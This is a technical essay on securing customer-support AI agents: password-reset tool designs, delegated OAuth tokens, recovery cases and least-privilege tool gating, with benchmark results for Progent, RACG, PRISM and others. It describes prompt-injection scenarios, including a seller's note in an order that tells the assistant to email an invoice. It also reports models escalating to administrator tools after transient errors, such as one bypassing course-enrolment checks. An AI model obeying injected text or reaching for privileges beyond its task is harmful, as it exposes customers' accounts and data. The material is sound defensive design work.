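The attacker can no longer reach phone numbers or security settings through the tool, so customers with two-factor authentication keep their accounts, though the attacker may still reset their passwords. The narrower action hardly helps everyone else, because a reset link is enough to take over their accounts. If 30% of the million customers used two-factor authentication, the worst case would fall from 1,000,000 takeovers to 700,000.

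A programmer can make Version 2 safer by adding a check that compares the address with the one on file, as Meta says it intended. But an honest user like Ana gets her link with or without the check, so the company may not notice that it's missing.

Version 3 removes the address from the arguments.

```
send_reset_link(username, contact_number):
    contacts = accounts.contacts_on_file(username)
    if contact_number is not in contacts: refuse
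    link = accounts.new_reset_link(username, key = RESET_KEY)
    send(link, to = contacts[contact_number])
```

The model now chooses among contacts that Ana has already given the company, such as 1 for her email address and 2 for her phone. It can't enter a new address, so her link can't go to one even if a programmer forgets a check. A check would still be needed if contact numbers ran across the whole company instead of starting at 1 for each account, because Ben could request a link for Ana's account and give the number of his own email address. The code above avoids this by looking up the number only in Ana's list.

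In the worst case, the attacker sends an unwanted link to every customer. He can take over an account only if he can also read messages sent to one of its contacts, such as a mailbox at a former employer or a phone number that now belongs to someone else. He can find out who has an account if the tool gives different answers for real and invented usernames, so it should give the same answer for both. These limits assume that no other tool can change the contacts. If one can, the attacker will use it first, as Ben did with the courier's phone number.

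Version 4 also takes the account out of the model's hands.

```
send_reset_link(contact_number, session):   # the application adds the session
    if session is not verified: refuse
    contacts = accounts.contacts_on_file(session.account)
    if contact_number is not in contacts: refuse
    link = accounts.new_reset_link(session.account, key = RESET_KEY)
    send(link, to = contacts[contact_number])
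```

The model fills in only `contact_number`. The application adds the session, which records who has logged in, without giving the model access to it. A manipulated model in Ben's chat can therefore send Ben's links only to Ben. To affect Ana, an attacker has to manipulate the model during her chat, perhaps through text hidden in a message from a seller.

The remaining risk is mostly a nuisance. The model could send Ana one link after another, and if each new link cancels the last, the one she clicks may no longer work. A limit of three links a day would stop the flood, but a manipulated model could use up all three before she needs one. Under Version 3, anyone who knows her username could do this every morning. An outdated contact also remains a real danger in Version 4, so the company should periodically ask customers whether their contacts are still theirs.

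None of these versions limits what the model writes in the chat. The model could still tell Ana that it has sent her link when it hasn't, or direct her to a fake login page.

The worst cases also change if the attacker steals the key. In Versions 3 and 4 as written, `RESET_KEY` can create a link for any account, and the tool's code decides where to send it, but a thief would bypass that code. The account system can prevent this by looking up the contact and sending the link itself, without returning the link to the tool. A stolen key would then allow no more than a manipulated model could do with Version 3. To limit a stolen key to what a manipulated model could do with Version 4, the account system would also have to identify the session each request came from, which it can't do from a shared key.

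### Rules in the prompt and rules in the code

A company can write "verify customers first" in the model's instructions, or it can build tools that work only after verification succeeds. Two recent benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) illustrate these designs.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 97 tasks at a fictional bank, with a second language model playing the customer. The agent's prompt requires it to verify customers before it accesses or changes their information. A customer must correctly give any two of four details: date of birth, email address, phone number and postal address. A full name or user ID is not enough. The agent must then log the verification.

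The model verifies customers itself. It calls a tool to read the customer's record, compares the details with those the customer gave, and then calls `log_verification`. In one conversation, a customer who has lost his wallet gives his email address, date of birth and phone number. The model looks up his record by email address, logs the verification and freezes his cards. Because the record enters the model's input before the customer is verified, the prompt has to tell the model not to leak it. The model also supplies the user and account IDs for later calls. Unless the tools check these IDs against the log, and something other than the model confirms that the log is correct, a customer could persuade the model to log him as someone else and then use that person's ID.

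Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Part Deux*, moved most of this work into code. Their agent, Rory, answers the billing line of a simulated electricity company. It asks callers for an account number, a full name and one further detail, which may be the last four digits of a payment card, a postal code or the amount of the last bill. A tool compares the answers with the company's records. If they don't match, the tool returns only the number of attempts left, so the model can't reveal which answer was wrong. The model can still invent an answer, though the prompt forbids it. Three failures block further verification.

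None of the account tools work until verification succeeds, though Rory can always transfer the caller to a person. After that, the tools use the account the caller verified, even if the model specifies a different one. This applies the design of Version 4 of the reset tool to a whole billing desk.

Both benchmarks proved hard, mostly for reasons unrelated to identity. At the simulated bank, the best agent, which used GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of tasks on a single try. No agent completed more than 13.4% of tasks on all four tries. Even with every document they needed, the best agent completed under 40%. About 4% of failures came from trusting the customer too much. In one task, the bank's system shows that a disputed charge is still under review, the customer claims that the bank has approved all his disputes, and many agents pay out the credits. This mistake resembles falling for an impostor,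 because the model acted on a typed claim that the records contradicted. A payment tool that looked up each dispute's status would have blocked the payment.

Meyer and colleagues ran 4,200 calls with fourteen combinations of voice software. After they removed calls affected by faults in the benchmark, the combinations completed between 17.3% and 44.7% of their calls. Agents followed the rule about access before verification in 99.0% of graded calls, but made all the required account changes in only 54.8%.

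The 99% figure includes calls in which nobody ever passed verification, which also count as respecting the rule, so it doesn't measure how often agents correctly identified callers. It doesn't measure how they handle impostors either, because the callers were genuine customers, some calm and some angry. The tools would have refused any early request for an account, so the other 1% probably consists of refused attempts, details that the model made up and grading errors.

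Comparing the two benchmarks' scores would not show which design is safer, because one uses text and the other speech, and they differ in their tasks, models and measures of success. The argument for putting the rule in code is based on how the designs work, since the tools would still reject Ben's request if he persuaded Rory that he was Ana.

Completion fell from 38.7% in quiet calls to 8.6% in calls with a television playing in the background, partly because agents mistook the broadcast for the caller and answered it. A prompt rule that depends on what the customer has said could fail badly in such calls, since the model may not correctly identify the speaker. The tools in *VAmoS Part Deux* would at least limit any resulting action to the account the caller had verified.

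A rule enforced in code can still be weak. To allow for misheard names, Meyer and colleagues used Soundex, an old method of matching names by sound. About a quarter of all calls, 1,027 of 4,200, passed verification only because of it. Soundex also rejects some correct names, such as "Camila" transcribed as "Kamila", because it requires the first letters to match. The other details are not very secret, since an electricity bill usually shows the account number, name, postal code and amount due. Ben could pass verification by taking one of Ana's bills from her bin.

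The lock after three failures may not stop a patient caller either. If Ben knows Ana's name and account number but has to guess the last four digits of her card, three guesses give him a 0.03% chance per call, or about 26% over a thousand automated calls. The lock therefore has to apply to Ana's account as well as to the call, even though Ben could then lock her out of phone support on purpose. The benchmark doesn't test this choice because each call starts with a fresh copy of the data.

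Some rules are hard to put in code. Rory's prompt requires it to quote a payment plan before creating one, and to confirm an email address before sending bills there. Whether a caller has really agreed depends on the conversation. If a company leaves such rules to the model, it can't count on customers to notice when the model breaks them. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, the simulated caller could hear the agent's assurances but couldn't see what it had done. The caller considered its goal met in 2,072 calls, but the agent had failed the task in 1,122 of them.

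In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a draft circulated for comment, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) apply the same preference to banks that let staff build their own agents. They want actions outside an agreed set to be "unavailable in software rather than prohibited by policy". They point out that a single counterexample would disprove the claim that such actions are unavailable, which gives testers something definite to look for.

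### How a request carries authority

The account system can enforce Version 4 itself only if each request shows whose authority it uses. A shared service credential, such as `SUPPORT_KEY`, identifies only the chatbot. If the credential had a role attached, the account system could refuse a password reset from a chatbot in the "invoice" role, but the role usually covers every customer.

A delegated token is a short-lived credential that lets an agent act for one named user within a stated scope. If Ana has logged in and wants an invoice, her token might contain the following:

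```
{
  "sub": "ana_r",                       the user
  "act": { "sub": "support-chatbot" },  the agent acting for her
  "aud": "billing-service",             the service that may accept it
  "scope": "invoice:read",
  "exp": "14:05:00"                     when it expires
}
```

The authorization server, which issues such tokens, normally signs them, so replacing `ana_r` with another name invalidates the signature. If Ben tricks the model into requesting his neighbour's invoice during his own chat, the token still names Ben, and the billing service can refuse. This comes close to Hardy's remedy, because the requester supplies the authority. The billing service must still determine which invoices belong to Ana. According to *Overlaying Governance* (2026), OAuth scopes limit what an application may do for a user but do not define the user's own rights.

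Ordinary OAuth doesn't produce this token on its own. According to *AI Identity* (2026), companies that use it unchanged for agents end up with poor substitutes. Either the agent reuses the customer's own token, so its actions look like the customer's, or it holds a permanent key with broad access, so its requests no longer identify the customer.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a chatbot can get a token to act for a user. When Ana logs in, she gets a token. The chatbot's application sends this to the authorization server as the "subject token", along with an "actor token" that identifies the chatbot, and specifies the service and scope it wants. The server checks both tokens and its own rules, then issues a new token that may be much narrower than Ana's. Ana's original token can also list who may act for her, in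 a field called `may_act`, so the server can reject an exchange by any other program.

The actor token is optional. Without it, the new token names only Ana, and the service that receives it can't distinguish the chatbot from her. The standard calls this impersonation. If the token names both Ana and the chatbot, the standard calls it delegation. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends delegation for agents because it creates an auditable link between the user and the agent. If Ana later disputes a refund, the company can at least see that the chatbot requested it.

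The expiry time matters because the exchange doesn't tie the new token to the old one. If Ana logs out or the company cancels her original token, the chatbot's token may keep working until it expires. One example token in the standard lasts a minute and another lasts an hour. With the shorter token, a company that discovers a takeover waits at most a minute for the chatbot's access to end, provided nobody can obtain a new one.

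The standard gives less control over chains of agents. If the chatbot passes Ana's case to a refund agent, the new token can list the chatbot as an earlier actor. But Jones and colleagues treat earlier actors as information for the record, and the service that receives the token must base its decision only on the user, the scope and the current actor. The billing service therefore can't use the list of earlier actors to enforce a rule such as "no refunds in cases that began with the chatbot". Instead, the authorization server has to narrow the scope at each exchange.

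*AI Identity* reports that a NIST project and industry guidance both identify the lack of a standard format for such chains as an obstacle to adoption. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to describe delegated actors across several kinds of token, but it is one engineer's draft and not yet a standard.

### Putting the arguments into the permission

A scope such as `invoice:read` names a kind of action but not its arguments. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes this as OAuth's basic weakness for agents, because a service can't distinguish the action a user wanted from any other action the scope permits. A spending limit doesn't solve the problem, since an agent told to pay $100 could still pay $499 under a $500 limit. The paper proposes tying each authorization to what the user asked for in their own words.

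RFC 9396 addresses part of the problem with an existing standard. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, add a field called `authorization_details`, which can state the amount and recipient of a payment, for example. For a password reset, it might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "password_reset",
  "actions": ["send_link"],
  "identifier": "ana_r",
  "contact_number": 1
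}
```

The standard supplies the first three fields, and the company would define `contact_number` itself. The authorization server must reject any field it doesn't recognise, so a misspelt limit causes an error instead of being ignored.

Under the standard, each action listed in a request applies to every data type listed. A request for the actions "read" and "write" on the data types "contacts" and "photos" therefore covers all four combinations. A chatbot that needs only to read contacts and write photos should send two separate requests, or it will also receive permission to change contacts. On a support desk, the same mistake could give a chatbot that only needs to look up account details permission to change them, which an attacker could use to take over an account.

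Detailed permissions help only if the model doesn't determine the details. If a manipulated model fills in Ben's invoice number and the server grants whatever it receives, the server will issue a detailed token for the wrong action. The standard calls for the authorization server to show the user the request and ask for consent. That suits a bank transfer, but customers who have to approve every lookup will probably stop reading the requests. For routine support tasks, application code can fill in the account from the session and leave only harmless choices to the model.

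### The Model Context Protocol and NIST's project

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to other programs. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) makes authorization optional, so a company can't assume that adopting MCP takes care of it. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, describes authorization as still optional in the current revision of 28 July 2026.

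The rules apply to MCP servers that a client reaches over the web. Under the 2025 version, programs that exchange text directly on one machine should instead take their credentials from that machine's settings. A support chatbot whose tools run on the same machine could therefore follow MCP and still use one shared key for every customer.

The authorization rules are fairly strict where they apply. According to WorkOS, the authorization server issues short-lived tokens that each work for only one MCP server. The client must name that server when it requests a token, and the server must check that the token was meant for it. A stolen token for the invoice server would therefore not work on the server that handles passwords. WorkOS says many developers still skip these two steps, although the requirement to name the server dates from June 2025.

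Digital Applied's *MCP Server Patterns for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) reports that the November 2025 version also forbids "token passthrough", where a server forwards the token it received to another service. This keeps tokens from reaching services they weren't meant for, but it means the company has to arrange a separate credential for the MCP server to use when it sends Ana's request to the account system. Exchanging Ana's token for a new one would keep her identity attached to the request, which a shared key would not.

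The July revision also covers agents that need more access partway through their work. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, a client that asks for additional scopes should keep the ones it requested before. That spares users repeated approvals, but a token's scope tends to grow during a long conversation as a result.

NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from February, outlines a project on how to identify agents and control what they may do. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* describes the plan as a laboratory demonstration with commercially available products, leading to a practical guide. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a 10 November talk on NIST's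 next steps, reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. Companies building support chatbots now can't wait for the guide. The guide may also be less useful to them than to others, because the proposal concerns agents inside organisations, where users generally have a working login.

### A locked-out customer has no session to delegate from

Token exchange requires a subject token that represents the person the agent acts for. Ana is locked out, so she has no such token for the chatbot to exchange. Version 4 of the reset tool rejects her request for the same reason.

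If the authorization server issued a token in Ana's name because someone typed her username, it would repeat ServiceNow's mistake of accepting an identifier as proof of identity. If the chatbot used its shared key instead, it would again be a confused deputy for anyone who asked.

A recovery case, which is a temporary record that the account system opens when someone reports being locked out, avoids both. It lists the account the person claims, what they have established so far and when the case expires. It permits only the actions that this evidence justifies. Neither RFC defines such a record, but a company can build one from ordinary components.

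| Established so far | What the case permits |
|---|---|
| Someone typed Ana's username | Send a reset link to a contact on file, or pass the case to a support worker |
| Someone opened the link | Choose one new password, on a page outside the chat |
| Someone logged in with the new password and any second factor | Nothing more: the case closes and Ana has a normal session |

At the first stage, the case gives the chatbot no more power than it had in Version 3, so it can't read Ana's orders, see her contacts or change anything. After the last stage, Ana has her own token, so the chatbot can get a delegated token and help her with the rest of her problem. A convincing story doesn't give the chat more authority at any stage.

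The chatbot still needs a credential to use the case. RFC 9396 also covers requests that a program makes for itself, with no user involved, in which case the authorization server checks the program's own policy. That policy could let the chatbot obtain a token like this one:

```
{
  "sub": "support-chatbot",
  "exp": "14:15:00",
  "authorization_details": [{
      "type": "account_recovery",
      "actions": ["send_reset_link"],
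      "identifier": "case-8841"
  }]
}
```

The token identifies the case but not Ana. If the chatbot presents it to the billing service, the service rejects it because it doesn't identify a customer. The account system looks up case 8841, finds the account and sends the link to a contact on file. The company is the principal for the reset link, because it has decided in advance that anyone may have a link sent to an account's existing contacts, so Ana's authorization isn't needed.

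Only the account system should be able to move a case to its next stage, once it detects that someone has opened the link or logged in. If the chatbot had a tool called `mark_as_verified`, the design would again depend on the model's judgment. The account system should also tie the case to the browser where it began, so that Ben can't continue Ana's case by typing its number into another chat. The link must still work in a different browser, since Ana may read her email on another device.

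A link is safer here than a code that the customer types into the chat. With a code, Ben could open a case for Ana's account, phone her as "the security team", ask her to read it out, and then choose the new password himself. Ana would normally open a link herself and choose the password. Ben would have to persuade her to forward the message, which is a stranger request and one the message can warn her about.

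Some customers are only partly verified. Suppose Ana knows her password but has lost the phone that receives her login codes. The case can record that she entered the correct password and let her register a new phone once she has also opened a link sent to her email address. It should not show her orders in the meantime, because her account requires both a password and a login code. *VAmoS Part Deux* uses a simpler version with two stages, unverified and verified, in which an unverified caller can only try to verify or speak to a person.

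If Ben opens a case for Ana's account, he gets no further than the first row of the table. He can tell the chatbot that he is abroad, that his bank account is at risk or that a colleague has already verified him, but even if the model treats these claims as true, it has no tool that would help him further. Ana receives a link she didn't ask for. But if she can no longer access any of the contacts on file, her case stops at the same row, and the company needs some other evidence that the account is hers.

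## Narrowing permissions task by task

Fixed limits on arguments don't determine which tools a chatbot should have in a particular chat. An online shop might connect its chatbot to a tool that changes the delivery address of a single order and an administrator's tool that edits any field of any order. Either can redirect Ana's parcel. The administrator's tool would be less of a worry if the model used it only when the narrower tool wasn't enough.

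### Whether models choose the weaker tool

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested this with 544 simulated scenarios. Each has a user's request and six tools, any of which could fulfil the request on its own. Three of the tools have lower privileges and three have higher ones. Two language models checked that every tool was sufficient, and then human reviewers removed scenarios where a lower-privilege tool was inadequate or the difference in privilege was unclear. The scenarios cover eight fields, including healthcare, government and databases. The higher-privilege tools exceed what the request requires in one of five ways: they use an administrator's authority, affect more people or systems than the user asked about, make a lasting change where a temporary one would do, skip a safety check, or expose more data than necessary.

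Every weaker tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, the first time a model called it. It worked if the model called it again. The stronger tools always worked. A model had five turns. Yang and colleagues counted its behaviour as over-privileged if it used a stronger tool before it had tried every weaker one.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites the main result as 6 of 11 models doing this in more than 30% of scenarios, which matches the original. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate at 64.9%, followed by Llama-3.1-8B at 55.9%. Weighting the published rates for each kind of excess by the number of scenarios gives about 43% for MiniMax-M2.7, 37% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 33% for Qwen3.5-397B and 32% for DeepSeek-v3.2. The other five range from about 22% for Kimi K2.5 to under 3% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

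Most of GPT-5.2's bad choices came after errors. Of the 53 scenarios in which it used a stronger tool, it went straight to one in 5, tried one weaker tool first in 13, and tried two first in 35. In one example, a user asked a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to enrol a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrolment tool returned a message that the service was temporarily unreachable, with an instruction to retry. Instead of retrying, the model called an administrator's tool that bypassed every check.

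Real tools don't fail on every first call, so the rates are closer to what would happen during an outage than on an ordinary day. The scenarios are also unusually clear. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that the reviewers discarded cases in which the contrast in privilege was ambiguous. A support desk has many such ambiguous cases. For example, it isn't obvious whether reading every customer's address is more or less privileged than changing one customer's address.

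### Prompts and training

Ordinary safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues applied AgentAlign, a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests, to two models. One model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. In the other model, that rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A likely reason is that the requests behind these choices are harmless, so training a model to refuse harmful requests does not address them.

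Yang and colleagues also tried a security prompt with instructions to prefer tools with the minimum necessary permissions, to avoid elevated privileges unless strictly required, and to retry or try other tools at the same level after a failure. These instructions almost describe how to pass the test. The prompt reduced over-privileged choices in three small Qwen models, but the effect weakened once the lower-privilege tools had started to fail.

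Training for this behaviour worked better. The models first learned from 1,994 example conversations in which a larger model compared the tools' privileges and chose a weaker one. They then trained on 1,199 other tasks with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for each attempt. An attempt received a base score of 1 if it finished with only weaker tools, 0.3 if it turned to a stronger tool after trying all the weaker ones, and a penalty of 1 if it did so sooner. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. Qwen3-4B ended at 39.7%, and a version of it that reasons at length before acting ended at 18.9%. The models kept at least 95% of their scores on three general tests.

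Part of the gain may be specific to the benchmark. In both the training tasks and the benchmark, each weaker tool failed once and then worked, so the models may have learned that pattern.

Even Claude 4.6 Sonnet, among the best of these models, called the stronger tool in about 14 of 544 scenarios, none of which involved anyone trying to make it do so. An attacker can rephrase a request until the model makes the wrong choice. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have, however it reasons. Training makes accidental calls rarer, but only a control outside the model can make them impossible.

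### One request through a policy enforcer

Suppose Ana has logged in and writes that she has moved, and that order 5512 should go to 12 Mill Lane. The shop's software has to work out what task this is. It could use a language model, a simpler classifier or a menu in the chat window. It then issues a policy for the task:

```
allow read_order               when order = 5512
allow change_delivery_address  when order = 5512
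                               and address = "12 Mill Lane"
```

As in the last version of the reset tool, the application takes the account from Ana's session, so the rules can't apply to anyone else's order.

The model calls a tool to read order 5512, and the enforcer allows it. In the order, Ben, the seller, has left a note telling the support assistant to email him the customer's invoice before changing the address. If the model follows the note and calls `email_invoice`, the enforcer blocks the call because it has no rule for that tool. It returns an error explaining why, so the model can go on to change the address.

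Some designs use separate programs to decide whether a tool call is allowed and to enforce that decision. In *SMCP* (2026), a proposal for a more secure Model Context Protocol, a policy engine makes the decision and the service that runs the tool enforces it. The engine can also allow a call with conditions, such as letting the model read an order only if the service removes the card number from the result.

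Now suppose the order record shows the parcel has already gone back to the warehouse, and Ana asks for a refund instead. The policy doesn't cover refunds, so the enforcer has to treat this as a request for more authority. The shop might allow small refunds automatically when the logged-in customer asks for them, and send larger ones to a worker. It should not widen the policy because of something in Ben's note.

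When the refund is complete, the enforcer deletes the policy and lets any delegated tokens expire. Otherwise, permissions from each task would accumulate over a long chat. The enforcer also has to recheck the facts at each call. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) warns that a permission can outlast the evidence that justified it. For example, the courier might collect the parcel between Ana's request and the address change.

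### Progent: a model writes the policy and a solver checks changes

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an enforcer that follows most of these steps. (This Shi is not the lead researcher of *τ-Knowledge*.) A Progent policy is a list of rules like the ones above. Each rule allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions, such as an exact value, a maximum or a text pattern. Progent checks each call against the rules that forbid it, then the rules that allow it, and blocks the call if no rule matches.

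A language model writes the policy, in a loop:

1. Before the agent starts, the model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes an initial policy P.
2. Progent checks each of the agent's calls against P, and either runs it or returns an error.
3. After a call, the model decides whether the policy might need to change. It does not see the call's result at this point, because the result could contain an injection.
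4. If a change might be needed, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy P′.
5. Progent compares the two policies. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that P allows. If A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the new policy takes effect immediately. Otherwise, someone or something has to approve it.

The comparison uses an SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver searches for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If no such call exists, P′ is no wider than P. Replacing "any address" with "12 Mill Lane" would pass, while adding `email_invoice` would need approval. The agent's authority cannot grow between approvals, even if an injection has manipulated the model that writes the policies.

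Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, Slack messages, travel bookings, and email and calendars while an attacker hides instructions in the data that tools return. With a 2024 version of GPT-4o, the agent carried out the attacker's task 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, and it completed about as many of the user's tasks either way. An older defence that removed whole tools without looking at their arguments stopped fewer attacks and interfered with more of the user's tasks.

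On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Handwritten rules brought the rate to zero because a person could specify which tools to trust.

In the main experiments, Progent automatically approved every wider policy to imitate a careless user, so the 1.0% result doesn't test the guarantee about shrinking authority. The low rate depended on the model rarely proposing a harmful policy. Shi and colleagues fairly present this as a worst case, and results from the other settings support them. On AgentDojo, freezing the initial policy let 2.5% of attacks succeed. Automatically refusing every expansion did slightly better than approving them all, and a careful human reviewer stopped every attack.

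Only 6% of proposed updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have little to do. The method also requires extra calls to a language model, at least one before the agent starts and one after each tool call.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that an injection in a tool's result could cause an update to loosen the rules. These objections appear to concern an earlier version. Step 5 addresses the second objection, but only if the approver doesn't approve everything.

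### Risk-aware causal gating: dangerous tools stay hidden

Progent rejects a bad call after the model has made it. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) describe risk-aware causal gating (RACG), which instead hides dangerous tools from the model until the task requires them and something trustworthy has authorized their use.

Engineers describe each tool in advance with a contract. It lists the facts the tool needs, the facts it produces, its cost, its risk level, and the facts that authorize it. For `change_delivery_address`, the authorizing fact might be that the customer has logged in. The software keeps a list of facts that are true so far, and searches for a sequence of tools that leads from them to the user's goal. It scores each sequence by

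total cost + λ × total risk,

and chooses the lowest score. Low-risk tools, such as those that only read, have a risk of 0. Changes that someone can easily reverse have a risk of 1, and irreversible or externally visible actions have a risk of 4. The company chooses λ according to how much it wants to avoid risk.

Suppose Ana wants to stop her parcel from going to her old address. Each tool adds 1 to the score, and a lower score is better. The chatbot could cancel the order in one irreversible step, for a score of 1 + 4λ. Or it could read the order, check the courier's status and change the address, for a score of 3 + λ. If λ is 0, cancelling is better, with a score of 1 against 3. At Iyer and Babu's default of 2, changing the address is better, with a score of 5 against 9. The two scores are equal when λ is 2/3.

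RACG then shows the model only the next tool or tools in the chosen sequence, and withholds any risky tool if the facts needed to authorize it are missing. If no tools remain, it shows the least risky tool that could establish a missing fact, such as a login check. If no tool can do so, it stops and requests outside help.

Only trusted programs may set the facts that authorize an action. A program that copies text from an email or a chat must not be able to set these facts, because an attacker could then authorize himself by writing the right sentence in a message.

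Iyer and Babu tested RACG on 182 tasks of their own, with a registry of about 100 tools. They wrote injections for 80 of the tasks, three per task. The agent was a simple program that obeyed an injection whenever it could see the tool the attacker wanted.

| Tools the agent could see | Injections that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100% | 100% |
| The ten that best matched the request's wording | 100% | 100% |
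| Every tool it could run at that moment | 75% | 100% |
| The next tool on the shortest route to the goal | 25% | 100% |
| RACG with λ = 2 | 0% | 100% |
| RACG with λ = 0.5 | 0% | 89% |

The zero follows from the design, because an agent can't call a tool that the software has hidden from it. The experiment mainly confirms that the code works as Iyer and Babu intended. When λ is too low, as in the last row, RACG picks a dangerous shortcut and then stops because nothing can authorize it.

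Iyer and Babu repeated the comparison with seven language models, including Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's Nova models. For every model, injections succeeded 25% of the time with the shortest-route method and never with RACG. The identical results are suspicious because they mean that all seven models called the dangerous tool every time they could see it. Where possible, the researchers required the models to call some tool at each step, and the shortest-route method may often have offered only the dangerous one. The 25% rate is therefore weak evidence of how easily the models fall for injections.

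RACG used 2,456 tokens per task, about 17% more than the 2,101 used by the shortest-route method. When Iyer and Babu let injections forge an authorizing fact, the injections' success rate rose from zero to 25%. They acknowledge that the most important gap in their evidence is the lack of a test on an independent benchmark such as AgentDojo.

RACG also doesn't check tool arguments. In the benchmark, reading an email can establish that the recipient is confirmed, which authorizes the tool that sends email. An injection in that email could then try to change who receives the reply. A support chatbot would have the same weakness if it used RACG with a reset tool that accepts any email address.

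### PRISM: finding out by experiment what a task needs

Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, determine permissions before the chatbot goes into service. They run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated copy of its environment, take tools away, and observe whether it can still finish. They define how necessary a tool is for a task as

P(success with the tool) − P(success without it),

with the other tools unchanged.

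One of their examples is an agent with 47 tools that looks for the cause of a failed software release and files a bug report. Removing the tool that reads cloud files cut its success rate from 93% to 5%, and removing the tool that creates reports cut it to 8%. Removing the command line made no measurable difference, although the agent had used it in 31% of runs, because the agent could read a copy of the logs in cloud storage instead. A company that set permissions from usage logs alone would have kept the command line, probably the most dangerous of the 47 tools.

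M tools can be combined in 2^M ways, too many to try. PRISM runs 512 experiments on each benchmark and trains a model to predict the results of the rest. It favours experiments that have uncertain outcomes, include high-risk tools, and leave the agent with few tools overall. It then groups similar tasks into roles.

For each role, PRISM looks for the set of tools with the smallest blast radius that still keeps the predicted success rate above a chosen minimum. Luo and colleagues define blast radius as the share of all high-risk tools that an attacker could reach from the worst starting point by using one tool's output as another's input. At the start of a session, a separate model reads the task description and assigns a role. If its confidence is low, it grants only the tools that the two most likely roles share and asks the user to confirm the others. This fallback was needed in 6.8% of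 sessions.

Across 325 tasks from AgentDojo and two other benchmarks, PRISM reduced the average number of tools from 45.7 to 9.9 and the blast radius from 100% to 15.9%. The agent completed 78.2% of tasks, compared with 79.4% when it had every tool. The whole process took about 13 minutes with 32 sandboxes running at once.

Luo and colleagues also ran AgentDojo's 486 injection cases. The agent carried out at least one high-risk action in 6.1% of them with PRISM, 20.5% with Progent and 58.2% with every tool available. Shi and colleagues reported a much lower figure for Progent, 1.0%, but the two tests differ. Luo and colleagues wrote the Progent policies themselves for each type of task instead of having a model generate them for each request. They also averaged over four models and counted any high-risk action, whereas Shi and colleagues counted attacks that achieved their goal. The comparison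 suggests that Progent depends heavily on who writes its policies, but it doesn't establish which method is safer.

PRISM controls only which tools an agent gets, so its parcel role would let the chatbot change the address on any order unless the tool itself prevents that. Luo and colleagues also warn that sandbox results may be optimistic, and that roles go out of date when customers start asking for new things.

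### Other ways to write the policy

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, object that handwritten policies require security expertise and that relying on a language model for confinement offers no rigorous guarantee. MiniScope instead uses the existing order among OAuth scopes, in which a broad scope includes narrower ones. It computes a minimal set of permissions for the agent's plan and asks the user to approve it. *Incomparable Minima* notes that a task can have several minimal sets. If a parcel is late, for example, the shop could compensate Ana with a refund or with store credit, and neither permission includes the other. MiniScope's choice between such sets depends on the costs it assigns to permissions.

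Surapani and colleagues describe two more methods. AgenTRIM reconstructs and verifies the tools' interfaces in advance, then filters the tools at each step. PAuth splits the user's request into parts and derives a narrow authorization from the wording of each part.

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, in which the agent can see what its permissions cost. It starts with a small baseline and can borrow more, up to a limit set by its owner. Each loan expires after a fixed time and draws on a budget that slowly refills. The price depends on the power of the permission. They suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. It also rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination, by a factor of

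1 / (1 − φ),

where φ is the largest share of any forbidden combination that the session would hold. One such combination is untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to change something or send data out. Holding one of the three multiplies the price by 1.5 and holding two multiplies it by 3. The system refuses the third outright. The session continues to count sensitive data even after the permission to read it has expired, because the data is still in the model's input.

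A support chatbot would have trouble following that rule. If customers' messages count as untrusted input, the chatbot would already break the rule by reading Ana's order and changing its address. Parkinson and colleagues have not tested their proposal, and they say how well it would work is an open question.

| Method | Who or what writes the policy | When | It depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A language model, with optional fixed rules from the company | At the start of a task, with updates after tool calls | An honest request and a careful approver |
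| MiniScope | Software, from the order among OAuth scopes | Before the agent's plan runs | Sensible costs for permissions |
| AgenTRIM | Software, from verified tool interfaces | At each step | Accurate descriptions of the tools |
| PAuth | Software, from the wording of the request | For each part of a task | An unambiguous request |
| RACG | Engineers, in contracts for each tool | In advance, with a new selection at each step | Correct contracts and facts that nobody can forge |
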